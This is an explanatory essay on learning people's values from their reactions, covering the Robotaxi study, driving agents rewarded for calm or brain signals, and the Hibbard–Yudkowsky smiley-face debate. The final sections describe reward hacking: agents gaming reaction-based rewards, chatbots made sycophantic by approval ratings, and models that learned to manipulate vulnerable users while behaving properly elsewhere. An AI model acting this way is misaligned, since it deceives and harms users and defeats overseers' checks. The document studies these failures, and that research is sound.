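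This is easy to fix. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes the same kind of reweighting for classifiers that are moved to a place where the categories have different frequencies, such as a diagnostic model in a new hospital. Alternatively, the designers could give the three rewards equal total weight during training, which builds the correction into the network. Both fixes assume that people react to a given reward in the same way in every setting, but someone who sees one crash in an otherwise good drive may react differently from someone who has just watched ten.

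### Multiplying one reaction after another

The update also assumes that reactions are independent of one another once the rewards are known. Real expressions can persist, however, as when a person frowns through an entire episode because they are concentrating. If the taxi reaches all objects equally often, a constant frown doesn't favor any ranking, because the network's output is the same each time and every ranking ends up with the same product. But if the taxi keeps returning to one object, the update counts the frown against that object on every visit, and dividing by the training shares would not correct this.

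Reactions can also fade over time. Candon analysed recordings of 72 people who played six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. In the later games, their faces moved less when the robot crossed to their side of the screen to help, though the robot's strategy had also changed by then, which could explain part of the drop. In a second set of recordings, of 40 people whom a robot photographed, expressiveness declined slightly over 24 robot actions, although it rose within each short series leading up to a photo. A mapping that learns from whole episodes without any record of what came before cannot correct for this fading, and may score a muted late reaction to a crash as a milder opinion of crashes.

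Multiplication also magnifies overconfidence, which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere note is common in deep networks. If the evidence in a face favours one reward over another by two to one but the network's output favours it by three to one, the difference hardly matters for a single event. After five such events, the correct odds are 32 to 1 and the program's are 243 to 1. The order of the rankings may well be right in both cases, so a test that checks only the winning ranking would miss the error. A program that uses the probabilities to decide when it has enough evidence would stop too early.

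### The test on held-out episodes

For the main test, Cui and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen episode from each of the 17 participants. They trained the network on the other two, except for half an episode per person, which they used to decide when to stop training. The program then ranked the three objects from the reactions in each held-out episode, and they compared its ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau. Because training is partly random, they trained the network four times and averaged the results.

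The rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = .0024). Without the gesture task, the p-value was .0207, so the program could beat chance without human annotations. The full network also had the lowest average loss of the versions compared, which included one that used only the face and one that used only head motion.

These p-values are evidence that the program did better than an average tau of 0, but not that it could tell a roadblock from a parked car, since a program that only recognized the passenger could average about 0.67. The program had also trained on other recordings of the same 17 people, so the test included new episodes but no new people. Not dividing by training shares probably made little difference here, because the taxi in these episodes followed its three plans equally often and didn't act on what the program inferred.

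Cui and colleagues also retrained the program to rank the episodes they had judged themselves in the human proxy test. With a few exceptions, it did badly on the participants the researchers had found hard to read and well on those they had found easy. One would expect this pattern if some people show less on their faces, in which case a better network would help only to a limited extent.

### Starting from the wrong belief

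The calculation so far assumed that the six rankings were equally likely at the start. A program could instead start by strongly favoring some rankings, perhaps based on a designer's guess, and would then need enough evidence from reactions to overcome that initial belief. Cui and colleagues tried six starting beliefs. They pooled the network's outputs from the held-out episodes, drew events from the pool in random order, updated the belief after each, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

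The program recovered the true ranking from four of the six starting points after enough events. This result is less impressive because the six included the uniform start and at least one that already favoured the true ranking. The program also had more events than any single observer supplied, because the reactions of all 17 people were pooled.

The hardest set of starting probabilities gave 0.9 to the ranking that puts the passenger first but swaps the roadblock and the parked car. The other five rankings split the remaining 0.1 equally, so the true ranking started at 0.02, making it 45 times less likely than the swapped one. The outputs in the worked example show why this swap is so hard to undo. If A, B, C is the true ranking, each round of three encounters favours it over A, C, B by 0.120 to 0.054, or about 2.2 to 1, so it needs five rounds to overtake. Each round favours the true ranking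 over the fully reversed one, C, B, A, by 7.5 to 1, so two rounds are enough to overcome the same starting odds.

Real faces separate the two kinds of collision less well than these invented outputs do. If each round favored the true ranking by only 1.1 to 1, it would need 40 rounds to recover. Cui and colleagues note that giving the network's outputs more weight speeds up recovery, but it also treats the network as more confident than it is and lets any bias in its outputs take hold faster. They recommend the uniform start unless there is a good reason for another.

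## How reactions differ from demonstrations, preferences and designed rewards

Cui and colleagues could not write down how likely a person is to frown after a crash, so they trained a network on the reactions of people whose rewards they knew. Programs that learn from demonstrations, comparisons or designed rewards usually skip this step because their observation models are based on the assumption that people tend to choose what serves their goals.

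A small Robotaxi scene shows how the assumption works. A passenger is waiting two squares ahead of the taxi, with a roadblock on the square between them. The taxi can drive through the roadblock and arrive in two steps, or go around it and arrive in four. With a discount factor of 0.95, the passenger is worth 5.42 points after two steps and 4.89 after four, and hitting the roadblock subtracts 0.95 points. Driving through therefore earns 4.47 points, and going around earns 4.89.

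### Three models of a choice

Suppose the person drives the taxi and goes around. The usual model of such a demonstration is:

P(ξ | r) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′))

Here, r is a candidate reward function, ξ is the run that the person demonstrates, and r(ξ) is its return under r. The function exp(x) raises e, about 2.72, to the power x. The sum Σ covers every run ξ′ that the person could have demonstrated, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks high returns. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best run when β is large. Researchers call a person who fits this formula *noisily rational*.

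If β is 1 and the person considers only these two routes, they go around the roadblock with probability 0.60. The probability would be 0.37 if hitting the roadblock carried no penalty, and 0.99 if the penalty were 5 points. A program that records the detour can therefore use Bayes' rule to lower the probability it assigns to roadblocks being harmless.

The standard model for comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, has the same form but only two options, ξ₁ and ξ₂:

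P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | r) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂)))

The two clips' returns affect a person's choice only through their difference. If the taxi hits a roadblock in one clip and a parked car in the other, the difference is 4 points, and a person with β = 1 prefers the roadblock clip 98% of the time. If one clip is only 0.1 points better, they pick it 52% of the time.

For designed rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a reward function to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training setting:

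P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β E[r(ξ)])

In this formula, r̃ is the reward function the designer writes, r is the one that describes what they want, and M is the training setting. An agent that follows r̃ in M produces runs ξ, and E[r(ξ)] is the average return of those runs under r. ∝ means "is proportional to", and β now measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

The formula scores the behaviour by what the designer wants, not by r̃ itself. Suppose the roadblock scene is the whole training setting and the taxi plans perfectly. Any written penalty above about 0.56 points makes the detour the better route, so penalties of 1 and 3 produce the same behaviour. Under the model, a designer whose true penalty for a roadblock is 1 point is therefore equally likely to write −1 or −3.

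To get actual probabilities, a program has to consider every reward function that the designer might have written and compute how the agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut in which the robot computes how it would behave in the training setting under the written function, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

In all three models, the person chooses from a set of options, each of which leads to some behaviour. They are more likely to choose an option if the resulting behaviour has a higher return under their own reward function.

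### The proposal that feedback is a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that many other kinds of human feedback fit this pattern. To model a new kind, a researcher lists what the person could have done and matches each option with the robot behaviour it stands for. The paper calls this matching the *grounding*. It is needed because a reward function scores robot behaviour and can't directly score a sentence or a button press.

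If a person switches off a robot, it stays where it is for the rest of the run, and if they leave the switch alone, it carries on. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the person prefers a stationary robot to one that continues.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential formula. If a researcher knows only the average amount by which people's choices fall short of the best return, the exponential distribution adds the least further information of all the distributions that fit that average.

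A choice can be evidence even if the person isn't trying to communicate. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that enters a room where Alice has been walking and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle. Many routes across the room would have broken the vase, so the robot infers that Alice cares about it. She wasn't teaching the robot, but she did choose her route to get where she was going.

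### Applying the model to a wince

Suppose an observer winces when the taxi hits the roadblock, but could have smiled or kept a straight face. The Robotaxi observers had no reason to think that the taxi would respond to their faces, so all three expressions lead to the same run, with the same return R. The formula gives the wince a probability of exp(βR) / (3 exp(βR)), which is one third for every possible reward function. If this choice model were right, an observer's face would contain no information about their values. But the best author in the human proxy test did much better than chance by watching faces.

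The model fails because people do not choose a wince from a set of options for its effects. They do choose actions like Alice's route or the press of an off switch for their effects, even when they do not mean to teach anything by them.

The model might still apply to a wince if the wince is treated as a punishment. Jeon and colleagues cover buttons for rewarding and punishing a robot, and they interpret a punishment as a preference for what the person expected over what the robot did. The same formula would make a wince more likely the further an outcome falls below expectations. This is plausible, but it is a psychological hypothesis about faces, even though it uses the formula for choices, and it needs its own evidence. It also doesn't account for smiles, which Robotaxi's observers produced around both good and bad events.

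Another objection is that facial expressions are partly tools for influencing other people, a view held by psychologists whom Cui and colleagues cite. A passenger might grimace to get sympathy from a friend in the next seat. This grimace has a purpose, but the choice model would need to include how much the passenger values sympathy, which isn't part of the taxi's return. The Robotaxi observers also watched in an isolated room.

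However, Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it. A frown would then be a choice, so the choice model would begin to fit, but a mapping trained on spontaneous frowns might stop working.

Researchers can't derive an observation model for spontaneous reactions from rationality, so they have to learn one from labelled cases, as Cui and colleagues did, or take one from psychology. This is a disadvantage because the choice formulas apply to any task for which a program can calculate returns, whereas a reaction mapping is supported by evidence only for people and situations like those in its training data. But a reaction mapping doesn't assume that people can plan, so it can be used with observers who have no idea how to drive the taxi but can still wince when it crashes.

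A program can use reactions together with other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds by multiplying their probabilities under each reward function, which is valid if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is known. A learned model of winces could supply one of those probabilities.

### What each kind of evidence reveals about the roadblock

If a perfectly rational driver goes around the roadblock, the driver's penalty for driving through it must be more than 0.56 points, the value at which the two routes earn the same. The detour doesn't show whether the penalty is 1 or 5, but a second demonstration can narrow the range. If going around took six extra steps instead of two, a driver with a penalty of 1 would drive through the roadblock, which would show that the penalty is below about 1.5.

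Comparing clips of the two routes gives the same information as the first demonstration, but a researcher can also choose clips that no sensible driver would produce. One clip could show the taxi hitting a roadblock and the other could show it hitting a parked car. This directly tests which collision people consider worse, which was hard to read from their faces. Comparing one parked car with three roadblocks would then help measure how much worse hitting the car is.

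A designed reward gives the penalty as an exact number, −1. But if the designer tested it only in this scene, inverse reward design treats it as evidence for any penalty above 0.56, the same range that the demonstrated detour supports.

A person can frown at a collision only if the taxi hits the roadblock. The frown is evidence that the person disliked the collision, or something else that happened around then. It can't show whether avoiding the collision would have been worth the detour's two-step delay. It also shows little about the size of the penalty, because frowns at losing $1 and $5 looked much alike.

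### Skill, effort, information and coverage

Demonstrators must be able to do the task, and designers must foresee how an agent will behave under the rewards they write. Someone comparing two behaviours only has to recognize the better one. An observer who reacts needs even less skill, but must understand what is happening and care about it.

Reactions also take no extra effort. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, points out that explicit feedback interrupts people and distracts them from their work. In her example, a robot helping someone make pizza hands over the cheese before the pepperoni. The person would have preferred the pepperoni first but doesn't think the mistake is worth pressing the "bad job" button for, though they may still roll their eyes.

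Reactions provide less information per minute than direct comparisons. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and the people who labelled pairs of driving clips for Zhuang and colleagues took about 18 seconds per pair, so they could provide at most roughly three bits a minute. In the human proxy test, the authors put 60% of pairs in the right order after watching a shortened episode. By a rough calculation, that accuracy provides 0.03 bits per pair, or a tenth of a bit for all three pairs. The best author's accuracy of 78% provides about three quarters of a bit per episode. Asking the observer which collision they minded more would take a few seconds.

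Demonstrations can provide far more than one bit, because each one rules out many reward functions. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds with 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions quickly but soon stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but ended up more precise, so the best approach was to start with demonstrations and then switch to comparisons. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and the experiment counted requests for feedback rather than time spent.

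Reactions have their clearest advantage with events that people would never demonstrate. A good driver doesn't hit parked cars, so recordings of good driving show how bad a crash is only where the driver gives something up to avoid one. Shah and colleagues found a similar limit in one of their test rooms, where the vase stood far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. Her behaviour contained no information about the vase, and the robot broke it.

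Designed rewards have gaps wherever the designer didn't think of something. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) note that designers usually discover these gaps when a car meets an unforeseen situation, then revise the reward and try again. Their program speeds this up by searching for situations where the designer's response would be most informative, which tend to be ones where the current reward function fails. In a simplified task where a car merges into the leftmost lane, the car's behaviour in new situations improved faster with this method.

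Observers don't have to foresee a problem to react to it, but the bad event has to happen or be simulated before there is a reaction to record. Repeatedly letting a taxi hit parked cars is acceptable only in simulation. Preference comparisons can cover the same simulated crashes, so reactions have this advantage only over demonstrations and designed rewards.

### Braking and taking over

A passenger who brakes or takes the wheel is both reacting and making a choice. As with the off switch, braking is evidence that the person prefers stopping to letting the car continue. Not braking is also evidence, since the passenger could have braked, whereas a blank face need not mean approval. The choice model doesn't fully explain an intervention, because how late and how hard someone brakes also depends on their reaction time and how alarmed they are.

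Recent methods model interventions in different ways. *Q-OIL* (2026) separates when a person steps in from what they do once in control. Its timing model depends on how the task has been progressing, and the researchers checked it against real interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats an intervention as an emergency stop, with a probability that depends on the current state and the agent's action. Its theory leaves out reaction delay, but its experiments include it.

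Another method, RLIF, uses only the moment when an intervention begins. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains, RLIF counts that moment as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. RLIF treats an intervention much as Cui and colleagues treat a frown, except that the researchers decide in advance that an intervention is bad.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, rely on the correction itself. Their agent drives through heavy traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. Once a second, the screen shows where the car is heading, and the person can take over with a gamepad if it looks likely to crash. The program records that the person prefers their own action to the agent's, both at that moment and in the next four states it predicts. It then trains the agent on these preferences with a Bradley-Terry-type formula,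 and also trains it to imitate the person's corrections.

They compared the method with others on roads that the agents had not seen in training:

| Method | Steps of human driving | Successful trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying demonstrations | 20,000 | 0% |
| GAIL, which also imitates demonstrations | 20,000 | 14% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, also from interventions | 4,900 | 46% |
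| Cai and colleagues' method | 2,900 | 76% |

The human expert succeeded on 95% of trips. Training with the new method took 12 minutes. Interventions can be much more useful than the same amount of demonstrated driving, probably in part because they come when the agent is about to fail. But their usefulness depends heavily on how a program uses them, since Expert Intervention Learning did worse than GAIL. In a separate test with a simulated expert, removing the preferences and keeping only the imitation cut the success rate from 81% to 42%.

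Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction and makes it accurately. Extending a correction too far into the future also worsens performance, because steering that is right now may be wrong a second later. Their method learns a policy but not a reward function, so it can learn that a person would steer away from a truck but not how bad they think hitting it would be.

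Ordinary drivers' corrections are less reliable. Schwager and colleagues assumed that drivers intervene late and overreact, so their assisted car adjusts for both habits when it learns speeds from pedal presses. The program first extends each intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. A press on the accelerator between 400 and 500 metres along the road, for example, would count from 350 metres. It then averages the driver's speed with the car's original speed and smooths the result. If the car was doing 80 km/h and the driver pushed it to 100, the car would aim for about 90 next time.

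These corrections form a small observation model for a reaction. They come from earlier research on delayed interventions and from pilot study data, and do not follow from the assumption of rationality alone.

The 43 participants drove a 4.5-kilometre simulated country road several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the one that learned. Interventions were active for 55% of the driving time with the ordinary system and 23% with the learning one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated the learned speeds higher.

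Everyone used the ordinary system first because the learning system needed their interventions as a starting point. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or getting used to the simulator. The learning system also learned from accidental interventions, and affected drivers found it irritating to undo the results. A few drivers preferred the learned speeds but were more satisfied overall with the ordinary system, mainly because the learning system's departures from the set speed came with no explanation.

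### A partner's next move

In Candon's pizza example, the person might also put the pepperoni to one side. Unlike the eye-roll, this action has a purpose, so a choice model can handle it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach at Yale in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Their robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles the pizza. It has the list of ingredients, but no information about the order in which the person wants them or how many they want on the worktop at once.

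The robot assumes that the person is noisily rational and that the same preferences govern what the person does and what they want the robot to do. If someone adds pepperoni before cheese, the robot infers that it should also pass the pepperoni first. It draws such inferences from every action, whether or not the person was responding to the robot. It can also learn from two buttons that mark its behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

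In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the robot estimated eight preference weights. Its average error was 0.25 when it learned from the buttons alone, 0.24 from the person's actions alone, and 0.15 from both. These conditions were favourable because the simulated people chose their actions by the formula the robot assumed. When Candon and colleagues gave the robot the wrong β for a person's actions, the errors grew. The choice model therefore also needs some facts about people, and in the experiment with real people the researchers estimated β for each participant from a practice pizza.

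Twenty-one people each made three pizzas with a real robot, after choosing their preferences from a list. The researchers ran the learning program on the recordings afterwards, so the robot didn't adapt during the session. They also calculated how often a robot acting on the learned preferences would depart from the best action:

| Evidence | Error in the weights | Actions that depart from the best |
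| --- | --- | --- |
| Buttons | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in error between the three conditions were not statistically significant (p = .07). The errors were several times larger than in the simulations, though the robot had only three pizzas to learn from instead of ten. Using the buttons as well as the person's actions lowered the error in the weights slightly but did not improve the robot's choices. For these 21 people, what they did with the ingredients was at least as useful as what they deliberately told the robot.

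## Reactions as evidence about a goal and reactions as the goal

A robot can use people's behaviour to estimate their preferences, as Candon and colleagues' pizza robot did, and then act on the estimate. A designer could instead skip the estimate and reward the robot whenever someone smiles, which can lead to the opposite behaviour.

Suppose an observer smiles at 40% of pickups and at 60% of crashes into parked cars, because a crash is funny even when it costs $5. (The percentages are invented, but Robotaxi's observers did smile around both good and bad events.) A taxi whose reward is the number of smiles gets an average of 0.6 per crash and 0.4 per pickup, so if passengers and parked cars are equally easy to reach, it drives into parked cars. A second taxi uses the same percentages only to work out what each object is. Each smile when it reaches an unknown object multiplies the odds that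 the object is a parked car rather than a passenger by 1.5. After enough smiles, the taxi avoids that object.

The taxi that works out what the objects are is a *belief-updating* agent. It assigns a probability to each possible reward function r and scores a policy by its average return:

value = Σ P(r | reactions so far) × E[return under r]

The taxi that collects smiles is a *reaction-rewarded* agent, which scores a policy by the reactions it should produce:

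value = E[sum of predicted reactions]

The belief-updating agent uses past reactions to choose a policy but places no value on causing a smile in itself, while the reaction-rewarded agent's whole task is to cause smiles. Robotaxi is belief-updating because it infers a ranking from faces and then plans for that ranking. Other driving studies have included a predicted reaction in the reward, usually alongside a reward for the task.

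### A reward for staying calm

When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse at the fingertip. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, measured this in four experienced drivers, who each steered a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes. In one recording, the driver's pulse weakened before the car hit a wall. The signal is appealing mainly because it can warn a learning agent before a crash, whereas a collision penalty gives the agent no information until it crashes.

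McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead. The trained network replaced the driver, so nobody had to wear a sensor while the agent learned. The agent's reward was:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The task was to drive fast, get far from the start or reach a goal. A collision scored −10 and ended the run. With λ = 1, training was ordinary reinforcement learning, and with λ = 0, the agent was rewarded only for calm.

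Middle values such as 0.25 worked best, and agents learned the task faster with them than with the task reward alone. At low values, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

For example, suppose driving has a task reward of 1 and a predicted calm of 0.6 per step, while standing still has a task reward of 0 and a predicted calm of 0.8. With λ = 0.25, driving is worth 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 per step and standing still is worth 0.60. With λ = 0.1, driving is worth 0.64 and standing still is worth 0.72, so standing still is the better policy.

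McDuff and Kapoor judged their agents by the task reward and by how long they drove without a collision, so they used calm mainly as a training aid. In one version they also phased calm out, from the whole reward in the first run to half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. Agents trained this way drove longer without crashing than agents with a constant λ of 0.25.

The network might have learned only that walls are frightening. To test this, McDuff and Kapoor replaced predicted calm with a formula based on the exact distance to the wall. The agent with the pulse network did better at driving fast, so the network had probably learned something more, perhaps the danger of turning sharply at speed. The driving results come from a network trained on one man's pulse, which was the hardest of the four to predict, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the others.

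Microsoft Research's *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about this work, expresses hope for machines "aligned with the values of humanity". The paper claims only that a weak pulse indicates situations associated with high arousal. People can be tense while a car joins a motorway and still want it to join.

### A reward for smiles

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, tried smiles instead. Five people explored a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them. A network learned to predict their smiles from the view ahead. The researchers then took a program that imitated a human driver and gave it a bonus for steering towards views with a high predicted smile. They let each version drive for 2,000 seconds, restarting it at a random place after every crash:

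| Steering | Average time before a crash | Area covered per run | Area per second | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted calm | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

With the smile bonus, the car covered more ground per run only because it lasted longer before crashing. It covered slightly less ground per second than without the bonus, although Zadok and colleagues present the bonus as a way to encourage exploration. The smiles may therefore have marked views with plenty of room to drive. Marking such views is useful in a maze, but it doesn't justify treating a smile as approval elsewhere.

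### A penalty for a brain wave

Zhuang and colleagues built a brain signal into the reward. Their participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove behind a car that braked without warning every few seconds. They had to reach their destination as fast as possible without colliding. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who got motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the driving.

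For the other 20, the researchers split the braking events into two equal groups, one with larger brain waves and one with smaller. A small network then learned to predict an event's group from images of the road, with 82% accuracy.

The driving agent loses up to 1 point per step when the network predicts a large wave. It also loses 100 points for a collision and a small amount for standing still, and its reward encourages a good distance from the car in front. Zhuang and colleagues trained five agents with each method and scored them out of 100 for how far they got, with deductions for collisions:

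| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Preference labels | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain wave | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The spreads are large enough that, if they are standard deviations across the five agents, the brain-wave agents' 13-point lead over preference labels in emergency braking has a standard error of about 22 points and could easily be chance. Their 63-point lead over plain reinforcement learning is nearly four times its standard error. On the left turn, they led plain reinforcement learning by 12 points, with a standard error of about 10. The brain signal clearly helped with emergency braking, but it may be no better than asking people which clip they prefer.

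A signal that doesn't measure what anyone values can still help an agent learn to brake. In some sessions, a computer controlled the accelerator and brake, and the participants only had to steer. The brain wave was much smaller in these sessions, even though the car in front still braked suddenly, so the wave's size depended heavily on how much the driver had to do.

The designers chose to treat a large wave as bad, which is sensible when a car brakes in front of the driver. But because the wave also grows with surprise, a driver who unexpectedly finds the road clear might show a large one too, and the agent would then lose points for something the driver liked.

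The brain-wave network may work mainly as a hazard detector. Zhuang and colleagues compared their method with five others, but none of the five replaced the network with a simple detector of braking cars. McDuff and Kapoor had tested a simple substitute of this kind, the distance to the wall. Without a similar test, it is hard to say what the brain recordings added.

The people in all three studies were also driving, whereas Robotaxi's observers only watched. A tight corner takes effort from a driver but may not bother a passenger. The brain signal was much weaker in the sessions where the computer did the braking, which came closest to a passenger's experience. A network trained on data from drivers may therefore predict poorly how passengers feel.

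### Parking, hiding hazards and provoking smiles

An agent rewarded only for keeping its passenger calm can earn that reward by staying parked, at least until the passenger notices that the car isn't going anywhere. Zhuang and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for standing still. They had to add the penalty themselves because the brain signal doesn't reflect the passenger's wish to arrive.

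A belief-updating taxi gets no reward when an observer stays calm, but it can get stuck. At the start, when all six rankings are equally likely, an unknown object in Robotaxi is worth (6 − 1 − 5) / 3 = 0 points on average, the same as standing still. The taxi in Robotaxi has to keep moving, but if it could stop and considered only the next object, it would have no reason to move. Nothing would happen for the observer to react to, so the taxi's beliefs would never change. A taxi that planned further ahead would explore, because once it identified the passengers it could collect 6 points repeatedly.

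A car that can darken its windows could keep its passenger from seeing how closely it passes a cyclist. If the reward is the passenger's measured calm, this works as well as giving the cyclist more room, and it takes no extra time. The pulse and brain-wave agents couldn't increase their rewards this way because those rewards come from the car's camera, not from a real passenger. But they might increase them by turning so that a hazard leaves the camera's view.

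A belief-updating car has no such incentive to hide the cyclist, because if the passenger's reward function penalizes near misses, it also penalizes the ones they don't see. But the car can still misjudge what the passenger values when the passenger misses something. Suppose passengers who dislike near misses wince at 60% of them, and passengers who don't mind wince at 10%. After four near misses without a wince, the odds shift by a factor of (0.9 / 0.4)⁴, or about 26, towards a passenger who doesn't mind. If the passenger was looking at their phone the whole time, the odds shouldn't change. Robotaxi's reaction mapping has no information about where the observer is looking, so it can't make this correction.

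A car could also make its passenger smile by playing a comedy show. An agent rewarded for smiles could earn more reward this way than by driving well. A belief-updating agent that takes the show into account learns little about its driving from the laughter, and has no reason to play the show just to get a smile.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley-face objection

Long before the driving studies, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics (*Super-intelligent Machines*, 2001). He argued that laws are ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He suggested first training simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recognition permanently into more intelligent machines as their source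 of reward.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. For example, a machine that maximized average happiness might let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He wanted the machine to care about each person as a mother cares about each of her children. He also suggested rewarding the machine for predicted future happiness and for measures such as health and wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, used the proposal as an example of failure in a 2006 draft book chapter. A recognizer trained on smiling people might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A powerful enough machine could then maximize its reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

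Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

In his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that the machine could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces perfectly well, but might still count both as smiles. Suppose its training examples are photographs of smiles, marked as good, and photographs of frowns, cats and boats, marked as bad. One rule that fits all of them counts only human smiles as good. Another counts molecular smiley faces as well. Both rules fit because the training set contains no molecular smiley faces. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will generalize as its designers would like.

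Hibbard had already answered a version of this argument by email. Hibbard (2006) wrote that people broadly agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had given up the idea of a permanently fixed recognizer. In his newer design, the machine kept learning what happiness looks like and was rewarded when people agreed with its classifications. Yudkowsky thought this design had the same problem, because the machine could now manufacture things that it classified as agreement.

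Hibbard was right that the example is weak, because a machine that keeps checking its classifications with people could learn that a smiley face isn't a person. But Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a recognition error. Even a machine that has learned exactly what people mean by a smile can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak. Once it is powerful enough, it could fix their faces into permanent smiles. This is a much better objection, because improving the detector wouldn't prevent that terrible outcome.

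Hibbard (2014) eventually accepted a similar criticism in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceding that his original proposal could lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. He proposes instead that the machine judge possible futures by the values people have now. It would show a simulated future to a model of each present person, ask for a score between 0 and 1, and average the scores. A future in which surgeons have given everyone a permanent smile would presumably score badly, because the scores would come from models of people who haven't had the surgery.

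This would remove the machine's reason to change people's values, provided its models of people are accurate. But people's values also change for good reasons, and Hibbard doesn't want machines to serve outdated ones forever, so he has the machine relearn people's values periodically, whether or not doing so serves its current values.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies have trained chatbots on signs of users' approval, though nobody has built a superintelligence that maximizes smiles. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot at Meta on the hearts that users can attach to its messages. Giving a heart is more deliberate than smiling, but users who give one aren't necessarily trying to train the chatbot.

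Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict which responses would get hearts. They then used it to score ten earlier chatbots that had not been trained on hearts. The model's average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in how often users gave hearts.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

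| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest weight said goodbye every time.

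The prediction model worked as Han and colleagues intended, since users gave more hearts. But rewarding hearts also encouraged more goodbyes, even though a heart at the end of a good conversation doesn't mean the user wanted it to end. A belief-updating system could have allowed for this by treating a heart on a goodbye as evidence about the whole conversation.

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The updated model was more sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. For example, it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company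 began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret. But long-term satisfaction is also a reaction, and a chatbot could increase it without benefiting the user.

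Some users are also easier to manipulate than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

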